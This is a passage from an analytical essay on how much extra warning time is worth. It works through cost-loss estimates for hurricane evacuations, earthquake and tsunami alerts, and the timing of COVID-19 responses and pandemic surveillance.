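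Molina and Rudik cite some direct evidence that earlier notice helps. A study by Vaibhav Anand found that earlier advisories about winter storms reduced car crashes. But forecasts made months ahead seem to be worth less. Molina and Rudik also cite research in which seasonal hurricane forecasts, issued once a year, had no apparent effect on the prices of financial options.

Evacuation depends on warning time more than any other precaution, and is also one of the most expensive. For years the usual estimate of its cost was a million dollars per mile of coast evacuated. Whitehead's *One Million Dollars per Mile?*, first published in 2003, tried to improve on that estimate by surveying North Carolina residents. It put the cost at between $1.8 million and $91 million per storm in 2023 prices.

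Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, used mobile phone locations to see where people went during twelve hurricanes between 2018 and 2023. They inferred the cost of leaving from the journeys people were willing to make. Their estimates range from $11 million to more than $120 million per storm, excluding hotel bills. On average, that was about a tenth of the value of the lives lost in the same storm, though in some weaker storms the evacuation cost exceeded that value. They caution that this comparison does not show whether an evacuation was worthwhile, which depends on how many more people would have died without it.

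The cost-loss model gives a rough test of when to evacuate. American agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, a figure called the "value of a statistical life". When a hurricane is certain to hit, a $120 million evacuation is therefore worthwhile if it saves 12 lives. If officials order it several days earlier, when the chance of a hit is one in four, it has to save 48 lives if the hurricane hits. Early evacuation therefore makes most sense where a hurricane could kill many people or where leaving takes a long time.

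Leaving late can also cost more. A household typically spent $350 to $550 on an evacuation twenty years ago, in today's dollars, and $1,500 to $3,000 in recent hurricanes, according to *1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?*, a report by the Alabama public radio station WBHM. The economist Pallab Mozumder told the station that costs have risen partly because more storms now strengthen quickly and catch people off guard.

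Gellman and colleagues also found that people responded much more to mandatory evacuation orders than to information. Communities under a mandatory order were willing to pay almost twice as much to leave as those without one. Voluntary orders and National Weather Service alerts made no measurable difference to that amount, although people did go out less after an alert. An accurate, early forecast may therefore save few lives until an official orders an evacuation.

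### Deaths in Bangladesh, 1970 and 2020

In the United States, better hurricane forecasts mostly save property. Forecasts that underestimated the wind also led to more deaths, but most of the extra cost was property losses. The best-known evidence that warnings save lives comes from Bangladesh.

Cyclone Bhola killed hundreds of thousands of people in East Pakistan in 1970. The region became independent as Bangladesh the next year and invested in weather forecasting, shelters and a network of coastal volunteers. In 2020, Cyclone Amphan struck the same area and killed 26 people there. *UN unveils global 'early warning' system for disasters at $3 billion* (AFP, 2022) describes the two storms as similarly strong and presents the lower death toll as evidence that early warnings work.

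A fall that large is probably not luck, but we can't tell from two storms how much of it was due to warnings. Storms with similar winds can raise the sea by very different amounts, depending on the tide and the shape of the coast. Bangladesh also changed in many other ways over those fifty years, gaining better roads, stronger houses and telephones. AFP's wider figures have the same weakness. The UN says that disasters kill eight times as many people in countries with inadequate infrastructure as in countries with strong measures in place, but the first group is probably also poorer, with weaker buildings and fewer hospitals.

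Even with perfect data, the credit for lives saved could not be divided neatly between warnings and shelters, because each saves more lives when the other exists. Suppose a cyclone would kill 1,000 people in a district with neither. With warnings alone, some people get away inland and 800 die. With shelters alone, a few people reach them as the water rises and 900 die. With both, 50 die. Introducing warnings therefore saves 200 lives if there are no shelters and 850 if there are, and both figures are correct measures of what warnings achieve.

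In the cost-loss model, shelters increase the avoidable loss and volunteers increase the response rate. Forecasters warned of a cyclone in April 1991, and the volunteer network was almost twenty years old, but there were far too few shelters for the people living on the coast, and well over 100,000 of them died.

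## Earthquakes and tsunamis: warnings of seconds to hours

Forecasters can track a cyclone for days, but nobody can predict an earthquake, so earthquake warnings go out only after the ground has begun to move, and people get seconds to react. Tsunamis from large undersea earthquakes reach nearby coasts in minutes and distant ones in hours. With both hazards, very short warnings have helped mainly where machines responded automatically or people had practised what to do.

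### Outrunning the shaking

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the rock: P-waves, which seldom do damage, and S-waves, which do most of the damage but travel about half as fast, at roughly 3.5 km per second. Sensors near the starting point detect the P-waves, computers estimate the earthquake's size and position, and an alert goes out by radio or the internet, far faster than either wave. People further away may get the alert before the S-waves arrive.

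Each step takes a few seconds, and S-waves cover 25 km in about seven seconds, so people close to the epicentre, the point above where the earthquake starts, feel the strong shaking before any alert can reach them. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the ShakeAlert public warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, puts the radius of this "blind zone" at about 25 km (USGS, 2020). That estimate assumes that alerts reach phones within two or three seconds, which was faster than American networks could deliver them at the time.

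Beyond the blind zone, warning time increases by about seven seconds for every 25 km. Gobbato, Shome and Woo (2017), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of a Public Californian Earthquake Early Warning System*, estimate it at 8 seconds at 50 km and 22 seconds at 100 km. But shaking usually weakens with distance, so people who get more warning tend to need it less. Strauss (2015), in *Vital seconds*, describes getting about ten seconds' warning of the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, from a test version of a phone app. She got her family under the kitchen table, though she admits they would have been just as safe in bed. Napa, where the damage occurred, was in the blind zone.

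### Waiting for certainty uses up the time

A large earthquake starts just like a small one. It grows as the break spreads along the fault, which can take more than a minute. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning people can get given this. They imagined a system that has no delays and always measures the earthquake's current size correctly, but cannot predict its final size.

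This system needs about 4 seconds to warn someone 100 km away of light shaking, because it must first determine that the earthquake will reach magnitude 6.7. It needs about 18 seconds to warn someone 65 km away of strong shaking, because only a magnitude 8 earthquake would shake that place so hard. By then the S-waves have almost arrived.

Their main example is a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south to San Francisco. This is close to the best case for a warning, because it starts so far from the city. The last column of the table deducts the five seconds that Minson and colleagues suggest as an example, two for the system's delays and three for the user to act.

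| San Francisco gets an alert once the system expects | Time since the start | Warning | Time left after delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light shaking | 20 s | 48 s | 43 s |
| Moderate shaking | 38 s | 33 s | 28 s |
| Strong shaking | 54 s | 19 s | 14 s |
| Very strong shaking | 67 s | 8 s | 3 s |

A user who waits until very strong shaking is expected loses 40 of the 48 seconds of warning. Acting at the first sign of light shaking keeps that time, but it also means acting on many earthquakes that stop growing and do no harm. The trade-off between early and accurate warnings is unusually harsh for earthquakes because only the earthquake's growth shows whether it will be dangerous.

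Waiting also causes misses. A follow-up study led by Minson, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, considers a factory that asks for alerts only when the expected shaking is strong enough to damage its equipment. The factory would get no alert for most of the shaking that does cause damage, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones and occasionally one shakes a place much harder than its size suggests. For a user who experiences damaging shaking twice a decade, the system could catch nearly all of it only by also sending about four false alarms a decade. By the cost-loss rule, acting on these alerts is worthwhile for anyone whose protection costs less than a third of the avoidable loss.

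*Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* proposes a method for Japan's bullet trains that is less likely to underestimate an earthquake's magnitude. On 9,737 past recordings, it would have triggered 1,970 warnings, compared with 1,314 under the existing method. The extra stops might well be worthwhile, because a needless stop only delays passengers, while a derailment at full speed could kill hundreds of them.

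The American public seems to make a similar choice. Two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019 shook Los Angeles too weakly to trigger the city's alert app. Residents complained that they had received no alert, and the city lowered the app's threshold from light shaking to weak. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in rural Mendocino County set off alerts to more than a million people, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). The first alert put the magnitude at 6.0. *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert* (Barmann, 2026) reports that people in San Francisco hardly felt the earthquake.

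### What people can do in 5, 20 or 60 seconds

*Simulating human behavior under earthquake early warning* (Wood, McBride and colleagues, 2025) simulated one person in a ground-floor flat in Seattle. After the alert, the person paused for 2 to 6 seconds to take it in, a delay based on videos of people in a 2018 Alaska earthquake. The person then walked to the nearest cover. Reaching it took 6 to 7 seconds on average, depending on walking speed, and leaving the building took 12 to 15. These times are optimistic, because the simulated person always knew where the nearest table was and the clock stopped before they had crawled under it.

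With five seconds of warning, most people can only drop to the floor or step away from a shelf. With twenty, many can reach a table, or get out of a ground-floor flat if the building is likely to collapse. With sixty, they could leave most low buildings, but few people get that much warning of violent shaking. The main exceptions are earthquakes that start far offshore. When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan in 2011, people on the east coast got up to 15 seconds of warning, and Tokyo could have had about a minute if the warning system had not underestimated the magnitude.

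Automated systems can respond to an alert without waiting for a person to interpret it. Fire station doors can open before shaking jams their frames, and lifts can stop at the next floor. BART, the San Francisco area's rail network, needs about 10 seconds to slow a train from 70 to 40 miles per hour. It can't count on stopping trains where the shaking is worst, but a slower train is less likely to derail. USGS reports that BART's trains slowed automatically after a magnitude 4 earthquake in Oakland in August 2015. BART has also spent more than $1 billion strengthening its structures, which protects passengers whether or not a warning arrives.

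The most quoted figures on automatic shutdown come from a Japanese microchip factory. Two earthquakes in 2003 did $15 million of damage there. The owner, OKI, then installed a $600,000 warning system, and two similar earthquakes did $200,000 of damage, according to Scientific American's *Who Will Pay for an Earthquake Warning System on the West Coast?*. One factory is weak evidence, since no two earthquakes shake a building in the same way and owners often strengthen a damaged plant when they repair it. Even so, a saving several times smaller would have paid for the system.

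Such cases are rarer than one might expect. *Practical limitations of Earthquake Early Warning* (Wald, 2020) cites a survey in which few Japanese businesses had connected alerts to their machines, though they had been able to for more than a decade. In another Japanese survey, most respondents from the public said that alerts had helped them prepare mentally, rather than prompting them to do anything. People near an earthquake can usually feel the P-waves too, and someone who has practised will drop and take cover at the first tremor. A fair estimate of an alert's value would count only what it adds to that response.

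Delivery can also fail. ShakeAlert sent 51 public alerts between October 2019 and the end of 2021, all for earthquakes that did little damage. Rowan (2022), in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, found that phone apps usually delivered the alerts within five seconds. The government's own emergency messages often took longer or never arrived.

### Whether California's system pays for itself

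The best-known case for the system is *Benefits and Costs of Earthquake Early Warning*, a 2016 paper by Strauss and her colleague Richard Allen. They argued that warnings could prevent more than half of earthquake injuries. They estimated that in a repeat of the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles at magnitude 6.7, people taking cover would save $1 billion to $2 billion. At the time, the system was expected to cost about $38 million to build and $16 million a year to run, so one such earthquake every sixty years would roughly pay for it.

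Wald objects that nearly all the injuries at Northridge, and all the deaths, occurred where no warning could have arrived in time. The earthquake also struck at 4:30 in the morning, when almost everyone was in bed. Both seem to me valid criticisms of the dollar estimate, but they don't show how much warnings would save in a larger earthquake, which would do damage well beyond the blind zone.

Gobbato and colleagues, who model catastrophe risk for insurers, simulated five larger earthquakes half a million times each. They assumed that a warning saves nobody in a building that collapses. In the simulations, warnings saved about 100 lives in a repeat of the great southern California earthquake of 1857, but only about 20 in a repeat of the 1906 earthquake, because San Francisco was in the blind zone and most people were asleep. Over thirty years, they expect warnings to save more than 50 lives.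 At $10 million per life, that is worth about $500 million, just above the $483 million it would cost to run the system.

The result depends on how often large earthquakes happen. If each of the five struck once, warnings would save about 310 lives in total, so an expected saving of 50 implies that each has, on average, about a one in six chance of happening within thirty years. Gobbato and colleagues say they took a "risk-averse stance" on these probabilities, which presumably means leaning towards the high side. The past was quieter, with earthquakes killing just over 200 people in California in sixty years, or about 100 per thirty years. Gobbato and colleagues judge that warnings could probably have saved fewer than half of them.

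Costs have also risen. Rowan gives a 2018 estimate of about $40 million a year for running ShakeAlert in all three states. To justify that cost by lives saved alone, the system would have to save 120 people in thirty years, more than earthquakes killed in California in an average thirty years of the recent past. Avoided injuries, fires and derailments could make up the difference, as could a great earthquake off Oregon and Washington, where cities would get more warning. The case for the system is reasonable, but it depends on disasters that have not happened in the past sixty years.

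### A week's notice of a small probability

On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off the Japanese island of Kyushu, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, a fault zone that has produced some of Japan's deadliest earthquakes and tsunamis. That evening the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a much larger earthquake had become more likely. Of the 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 in worldwide records, six (0.4 percent) were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of at least magnitude 8. In a normal week, the chance of a great Nankai earthquake is about 0.1 percent.

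The government asked people to carry on with their lives for a week while checking their supplies and escape routes. But shoppers emptied shelves of bottled water, holidaymakers cancelled trips at the height of the summer season, and the prime minister called off a visit to Central Asia. Bullet trains ran more slowly on part of the line to Osaka. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches and estimated its losses at about ¥500 million ($3 million). Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, estimated the loss of travel spending at almost ¥200 billion (about $1.3 billion). No great earthquake came, and the advisory lapsed.

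At $10 million per life, spending $1.3 billion is worthwhile if it saves at least 130 lives in expectation. Because the earthquake had only a 0.4 percent chance of happening, the advisory would have had to save about 32,000 people if it struck that week. The government's worst case is about 300,000 deaths, most of them from the tsunami, so saving that many people is possible but far from certain. The cost was probably lower than Kiuchi's figure, because people who cancel a holiday often travel later or spend the money on something else. Most of the cost also came from steps the government had not asked for. Checking an escape route takes almost no time or money and is easily worth doing at odds of one in 250.

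California issued a vaguer notice in 2016, after a swarm of small earthquakes near the San Andreas Fault. It put the chance of a major earthquake in the next week at 0.03 to 1 percent (STRUCTURE magazine, 2017). Someone for whom precautions were worthwhile only above a 0.4 percent chance could not tell from that range whether to take them. Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are usually more like these notices than like an earthquake alert, because they describe a raised probability over some period, not an event that has already started.

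### Tsunamis that arrive within minutes

After Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 11 March 2011, the Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning in three minutes. For speed, it relied on an early magnitude estimate of 7.9, from a method that could not measure magnitudes much above 8. The earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as that estimate implied. The first warning forecast waves of 3 metres for the prefectures of Iwate and Fukushima and 6 metres for Miyagi. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, the agency doubled the forecast for Iwate and Fukushima and raised Miyagi's to more than 10 metres, but by then the power had failed in many places and some people never heard the correction.

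The waves exceeded 10 metres in many towns, and in places the water climbed nearly 40 metres up the hillsides. About 18,500 people died or went missing, almost all because of the tsunami. Some had stayed where they were because the forecast was for 3-metre waves, which would not have topped their sea wall. A warning that told them to run for high ground without giving a height would have served them better. Since 2013, the agency's first warnings for the very largest earthquakes have described the expected waves only as "huge" or "high", and the agency adds heights when it has better data.

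People used the same half hour or so very differently. In Kamaishi, schools had drilled their pupils to run uphill after a strong earthquake without waiting for instructions. Almost all of the nearly 3,000 pupils survived, including everyone who was in the schools' care at the time. At Okawa primary school, further south, teachers kept the children in the playground for most of the 50 minutes before the tsunami arrived while discussing where to go. The tsunami killed 74 of the 108 pupils and ten staff.

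Rehearsal can even replace a warning. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 reached the Indonesian island of Simeulue within about ten minutes, without an official alert. Islanders had learned from stories passed down about a 1907 tsunami to run to the hills when the ground shakes hard and the sea draws back. Only seven of about 78,000 inhabitants died. On the nearby mainland of Sumatra, where few people knew to do this, the waves killed more than 160,000.

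### Tsunamis that arrive within hours

The 2004 tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and Thailand and about seven to reach Somalia. Scientists at the Pacific warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes, though they first put its magnitude at 8.0 instead of 9.1. The Indian Ocean had no warning system, so the scientists had no sea-level data for detecting the wave and no list of officials to call. About 60,000 of the roughly 228,000 people who died were outside Indonesia, and most of them had an hour or more in which they could have walked inland.

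Two decades later, on 30 July 2025 (local time), a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, and this time the warnings went out. Japan told about two million people to leave the coast, Chile told about 1.4 million, and Hawaii also ordered evacuations. Waves of several metres flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk, near the earthquake, but nobody there died. A tsunami in 1952 had killed more than 2,000 people in the town, and the survivors had rebuilt it on higher ground. Elsewhere the waves were mostly small. Japan had forecast waves of up to 3 metres, but the highest it measured was about 1.3 metres. One woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff as she was evacuating.

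If half a day's disruption cost $50 for each of those 3.4 million people, the total would be $170 million, or 17 lives at the American value. If an evacuation would save 10,000 people from a large tsunami, it is worth the disruption whenever the chance of such a tsunami exceeds about 0.2 percent. Ordering people to leave after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake was clearly right, even though the waves turned out to be small.

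Officials can measure a tsunami before deciding whether to evacuate if it is several hours away, but not if it is ten minutes away. In November 2003, an earthquake off Alaska raised the possibility of a tsunami in Hawaii. A sensor on the deep-ocean floor measured a wave of about two centimetres, and officials cancelled the alert without evacuating anyone. The state estimated that this saved $68 million. At that cost, an evacuation that could save about 160 people, the number a tsunami killed in Hawaii in 1946, is worth ordering only when the chance of such a wave is above about 4 percent.

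### Valuing a warning that is needed once in centuries

After the 2004 tsunami, countries around the Indian Ocean spent more than $400 million on a warning system. The UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific has estimated that it will save an average of at least 1,000 lives a year over the next century. That comes to at least 100,000 lives, more than the 2004 death toll outside Indonesia. The system could save that many only if several such tsunamis struck within the century or if it were very successful on coasts that the waves reach within minutes.

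The geological record suggests that tsunamis of this size are much rarer. Layers of sand on a Thai island show that the last comparable one before 2004 struck there 550 to 700 years ago. Suppose one comes every 600 years and warnings save four-fifths of the 60,000 people on distant coasts. Warnings would then save an average of 80 lives a year, less than a tenth of the UN figure. This estimate is probably somewhat too low, because smaller tsunamis are more frequent and other sections of the same fault, such as the one off the Sumatran city of Padang, could break much sooner.

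If the system costs $50 million a year to run, each life saved costs $50,000 on the UN's estimate and $625,000 on the lower one. The second figure is well below the American value of $10 million per life, but far above the $35,000 to $175,000 that Hallegatte used for weather warnings in developing countries. Whether the system is worth its cost can therefore depend on whether disasters come decades or centuries apart. Nobody can determine that interval from the system's performance, because its operators may wait several lifetimes for a disaster. They also have to keep coastal towns practising throughout that time, though on Simeulue stories kept the lesson alive for 97 years.

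## Epidemics: why a week can change the outcome several-fold

Unlike the height of a tsunami, the size of an epidemic depends on how people respond, because each infection they prevent early also prevents the infections it would have led to. Extra warning time is therefore worth far more than in a flood, where warning beyond the first day or so adds little. Epidemiologists have estimated that acting a week sooner in the spring of 2020 would have prevented about half of US COVID-19 deaths up to early May.

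### The arithmetic of doubling

If cases double every d days, acting L days earlier divides the number of cases when measures begin by

2^(L/d)

When cases double every three days, acting a week earlier leaves about a fifth as many cases (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), and acting two weeks earlier leaves about a twenty-fifth. COVID-19 grew roughly this fast at first. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites a model of the Chinese epidemic that estimated 40,991 cases if measures had begun five days earlier and 351,874 if they had begun five days later. That nearly ninefold difference over ten days corresponds to a doubling time of just over three days.

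If the measures work, the later harm is proportional to the number of people infected when they begin. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each infected person infected 0.68 others on average during England's first lockdown. At that rate, 100 infected people infect 68 more, who infect 46, and the outbreak dies out after about 310 infections in all. An outbreak that starts with 20 people dies out after about 60. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, gives the general rule that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

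The table applies this rule to an epidemic that doubles every three days.

| When measures begin | Total harm |
|---|---|
| A week late | 504 |
| On the actual date | 100 |
| A week early | 20 |
| Two weeks early | 4 |

The benefit of acting earlier levels off, as it does for floods, because the first week removes 80 units of harm and leaves only 20 for the second week to reduce. The harm from delay keeps growing until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Acting a week later adds 404 units, five times as much as acting a week earlier prevents.

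Knock and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a detailed model of England, fitted to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys. They estimated that the first wave killed 48,600 people by 1 July 2020. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced this to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, while waiting another week would have raised it to 132,800. These changes are smaller than fivefold, probably because many people had begun to avoid contact before the lockdown, so cases were no longer doubling every three days.

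### Replaying the spring of 2020

The best-known American estimate came out in May 2020. The epidemiologists Pei, Kandula and Shaman simulated the spread of the virus through 3,142 counties, using data on commuting and other travel between them. They adjusted the model day by day to match reported cases and deaths, and so estimated how easily the virus was spreading in each area from 15 March to 3 May. Then they reran the simulation with the same sequence of transmission rates starting one or two weeks earlier.

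| Deaths avoided by 3 May | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New York area | 86% | 98% |
| Rest of the country | 38% | 85% |
| United States | 54% | 89% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. Nationally, the one-week figure is about 35,000 people. The New York figures are consistent with cases there doubling every two and a half days, but the benefit of one week was much smaller elsewhere. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the study, cautions that the study's results apply mainly to densely populated areas, and that its model is of limited use for deciding what to do because it treats all the precautions as one.

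A more serious problem is that the model shifts people's behaviour earlier along with the policies. Transmission fell after 15 March partly because governments closed things and partly because the news frightened people. Officials announced the first American death on 29 February, one day before the two-week scenario begins. At that point many people might have ignored an order to stay at home, and few governors would have dared to issue one. Pei and his co-authors acknowledge that compliance may lag when people do not feel at risk. In the terms of the cost-loss model, they moved the warning earlier but kept the response rate fixed, when it would probably have been lower. I would treat their figures as close to the most that those measures could have achieved. Early action was still possible, since South Korea and Italy were responding aggressively by the end of February.

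Estimates for Europe are of similar size. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19* finds that Italy would have had 44 percent fewer confirmed deaths by 3 May if it had imposed its restrictions a week earlier. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* finds that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths, compared with 23,000 in the model by Knock and colleagues. One likely reason for the higher estimate is that its scenario moves voluntary distancing earlier as well as the lockdown. The paper also finds that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, because there would have been fewer cases to bring down.

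### When the advantage fades

These estimates stop counting between May and July 2020. Whether an early start prevents deaths or only postpones them depends on what happens afterwards.

Suppose nobody ever contains the virus. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share of the population that eventually catches it, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

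R is the number of people each case infects at the start of the epidemic. Knock and colleagues put it at 2.8 for England, which makes z about 93 percent. The formula does not include the number of cases on any particular date, so a country that delays its epidemic by a week and then stops controlling it will have an epidemic of the same size a week later.

Less extreme versions of this are common. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier first lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. In England's second lockdown, in November 2020, each case infected about 0.88 others. Without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, the figure would have been about 1.05, and infections would have kept growing.

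Pei and his co-authors simulated what would happen if American counties lifted their restrictions on 4 May. In the simulation, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks, because people take time to fall ill and get tested, and then rose sharply. Waiting one more week to restore the restrictions led to about 32,000 more simulated deaths by July.

Timing also matters less if people have already changed their behaviour. *Estimating time-dependent contact* modelled an earlier start to the second lockdown in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, where people had already been reducing their contacts. Starting seven days earlier had no clear effect on hospital admissions in the model.

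Even so, postponing infections saves lives if better care or a vaccine arrives in the meantime. During England's first wave, the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 percent, probably because doctors had learned to treat the disease and hospitals were less crowded. Vaccination began in December 2020, so someone who avoided infection until the following spring had a good chance of being vaccinated first.

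### Time lost before and after detection

| Date | Event | Days since public notice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan doctor reports unusual pneumonia cases to local officials | – |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of them | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 20 |
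| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | 69 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency | 73 |
| 16 March | The UK advises people to avoid contact | 76 |
| 23 March | The UK orders a lockdown | 83 |

The COVID-19 virus probably began spreading among people in November 2019, give or take a few weeks, so it went unnoticed for perhaps one to two months. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, estimated how much sooner better surveillance could have found the outbreak. Wuhan had about 3,400 infections when doctors discovered it. Routinely testing severely ill hospital patients for new members of known virus families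 would have revealed it three days sooner, at about 2,300 infections. Testing wastewater would have been slower than the doctors, because one infected person is hard to detect in sewage from 650,000 people. Testing air passengers would not have helped either.

Much more time passed after detection. China took 20 days from the first public notice to confirm that the virus spread between people, although some doctors had suspected it earlier. Foreign governments could reasonably have waited for that confirmation before restricting their citizens. It is harder to defend the UK's waiting 46 days after WHO's emergency declaration before first giving general advice to avoid contact. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month", Firstpost reports. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions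 had come earlier.

South Korea had no earlier warning of COVID-19 than the United States, but it was better prepared to respond. Both countries confirmed their first case on 20 January. After an outbreak of MERS, a related virus, in 2015, South Korea had changed its laws so that it could approve tests quickly and trace people's contacts, and it approved its first COVID-19 test in early February. By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of COVID-19 in South Korea and about 350,000 in the United States, which is about sixty times as many per person. The countries also differ in many other ways, including how readily people wore masks.

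### What earlier detection is worth

Liu and colleagues also derived a formula for how large an outbreak is likely to be when a surveillance system finds it:

cases at detection ≈ d × R^g / p

Suppose a testing system raises the alarm after five positive tests, it tests 5 percent of infected people, each case infects 2.5 others, and results take three rounds of infection to arrive. The system detects the outbreak at about 1,560 cases. Testing twice as many people halves that number. Getting results one round sooner cuts it to 625, because the number of cases grows 2.5-fold each round.

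The benefit therefore varies widely between diseases. According to Liu and colleagues, hospital monitoring could have found HIV 110 weeks earlier than doctors did, because infected people can go years without obvious symptoms. Their poor result for wastewater in Wuhan depends partly on the size of the city's sewer system. Sewage testing would have found COVID-19 sooner than doctors did in areas of fewer than 480,000 people, and the median sewage plant worldwide serves about 30,000. A laboratory could look for an unfamiliar pathogen, including one made with the help of AI, by using metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample.

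Once scientists know what to look for, testing sewage can give them several days' notice of a new wave. In Attica, the region around Athens, the amount of virus in sewage predicted reported cases five days ahead and hospital admissions eight days ahead, according to *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*.

*Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* (Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues, 2026) estimates what such notice is worth. It assumes that the province, with about 14 million people, has one outbreak like the Omicron wave in ten years and gets no benefit from the surveillance programme in the other nine. One day's notice would prevent 81 deaths, and ten days' would prevent 702. The table shows the most the programme could cost and still be worth it if Ontario is willing to pay C$50,000 for an additional year of healthy life. The lower figures are for an outbreak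 in the tenth year and the higher ones for an outbreak in the first.

| Notice gained | Highest worthwhile cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1 day | C$12–13 million |
| 3 days | C$34–39 million |
| 5 days | C$55–63 million |
| 10 days | C$102–117 million |

The actual programme costs C$15 million a year, so three days' notice would justify spending more than twice that. But the calculation assumes the government responds with measures that cut transmission by 75 percent, and it leaves out what those measures cost anyone outside the health system. For a less contagious variant, three days' notice would pay for the programme only if there were at least six outbreaks in the decade.

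Even much longer notice can be worth little when the response is weaker. In *Cost-effectiveness of wastewater-based environmental surveillance for SARS-CoV-2*, Mvundura, Ngwira and colleagues (2025) assumed that masks and distancing would cut transmission by 20 percent. In their simulations, sewage testing allowed these precautions to start 20 days earlier in Blantyre, Malawi, and 10 days earlier in Kathmandu, Nepal, but the precautions mostly delayed infections. They report that starting earlier prevented less than 1 percent of the health loss in Kathmandu and about 6 percent in Blantyre, though their own totals imply nearer 3 percent for Blantyre.

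When Mvundura and colleagues also counted the output that people would lose by taking precautions, each additional year of healthy life cost about $1,000 in Blantyre and $11,700 in Kathmandu, far above the $61 and $249 that they considered worth paying. Almost all of this cost came from taking precautions for longer, not from testing the sewage. But when they assumed that precautions cut transmission by 30 percent instead of 10, the health gain in Blantyre became eleven times as large, because stronger measures can stop whole chains of infection.

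### Paying for capacity in advance

The world took about two years from the discovery of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people. According to Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, most of that time went on expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. They propose building the factories before the next pandemic, for $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. The world would then reach 70 percent about seven months sooner than if it invested only once the pandemic began.

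Glennerster and colleagues estimate how often pandemics occur from a record of epidemics since 1600. They use the full record to estimate the relative frequency of large and small epidemics, and its most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur. This gives about a 1 percent chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and add the value of lost output and schooling. They estimate that pandemics cost the world an average of $712 billion a year, almost three-quarters of it from deaths.

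They assume that vaccines can prevent half of this harm, and they count only the next pandemic that is at least half as severe as COVID-19. Having the vaccine seven months sooner has an expected value of $539 billion, or $504 billion net. They also changed one assumption at a time, for example by halving the likelihood of pandemics or valuing a life at $1 million, and the net gain always stayed above $288 billion.

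The estimate depends on factories that suit the next virus and still work when it arrives. Glennerster and colleagues allow for a one in five chance that no vaccine succeeds. They also note that some reserve capacity failed during COVID-19, including an American plant that could not supply vaccine as agreed because of contamination. They recommend using reserve factories to make other vaccines between pandemics, which would keep them in working order.

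Companies are unlikely to build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021.

If saving seven months is worth $539 billion, each month saved is worth about $77 billion. At that rate, the three days that hospital monitoring would have gained in Wuhan are worth nearly $8 billion, more than the $5.3 billion that the US government has proposed spending on early-warning systems over seven to ten years. But this holds only if every later step would also have come three days earlier. In 2020 most Western governments waited until people were dying in their own countries, so earlier news from Wuhan would probably have changed little.

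Detection is worth most when it comes early enough for a response team to contain the outbreak. Suppose a country's contact tracers can handle 1,000 cases at once, and an outbreak that doubles every three days has reached 2,500 cases when they start. They can't keep up, and the virus spreads across the country. If they had started a week earlier, they would have faced about 500 cases and could have stopped it. In a country without tracers or any other way to contain the outbreak, an extra week's notice only delays the epidemic by a few days.

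## False alarms and ignored warnings: tornadoes, a volcano and a famine

Extra notice of an epidemic, flood or storm is useful only if people believe the warning and somebody acts on it. Frequent false alarms may weaken that belief. American tornado warnings are the best test of this, because about three in four are false and the National Weather Service has decades of records on them. Governments have also failed to act on correct warnings, including those before a volcanic eruption in Colombia in 1985 and a famine in Somalia in 2011.

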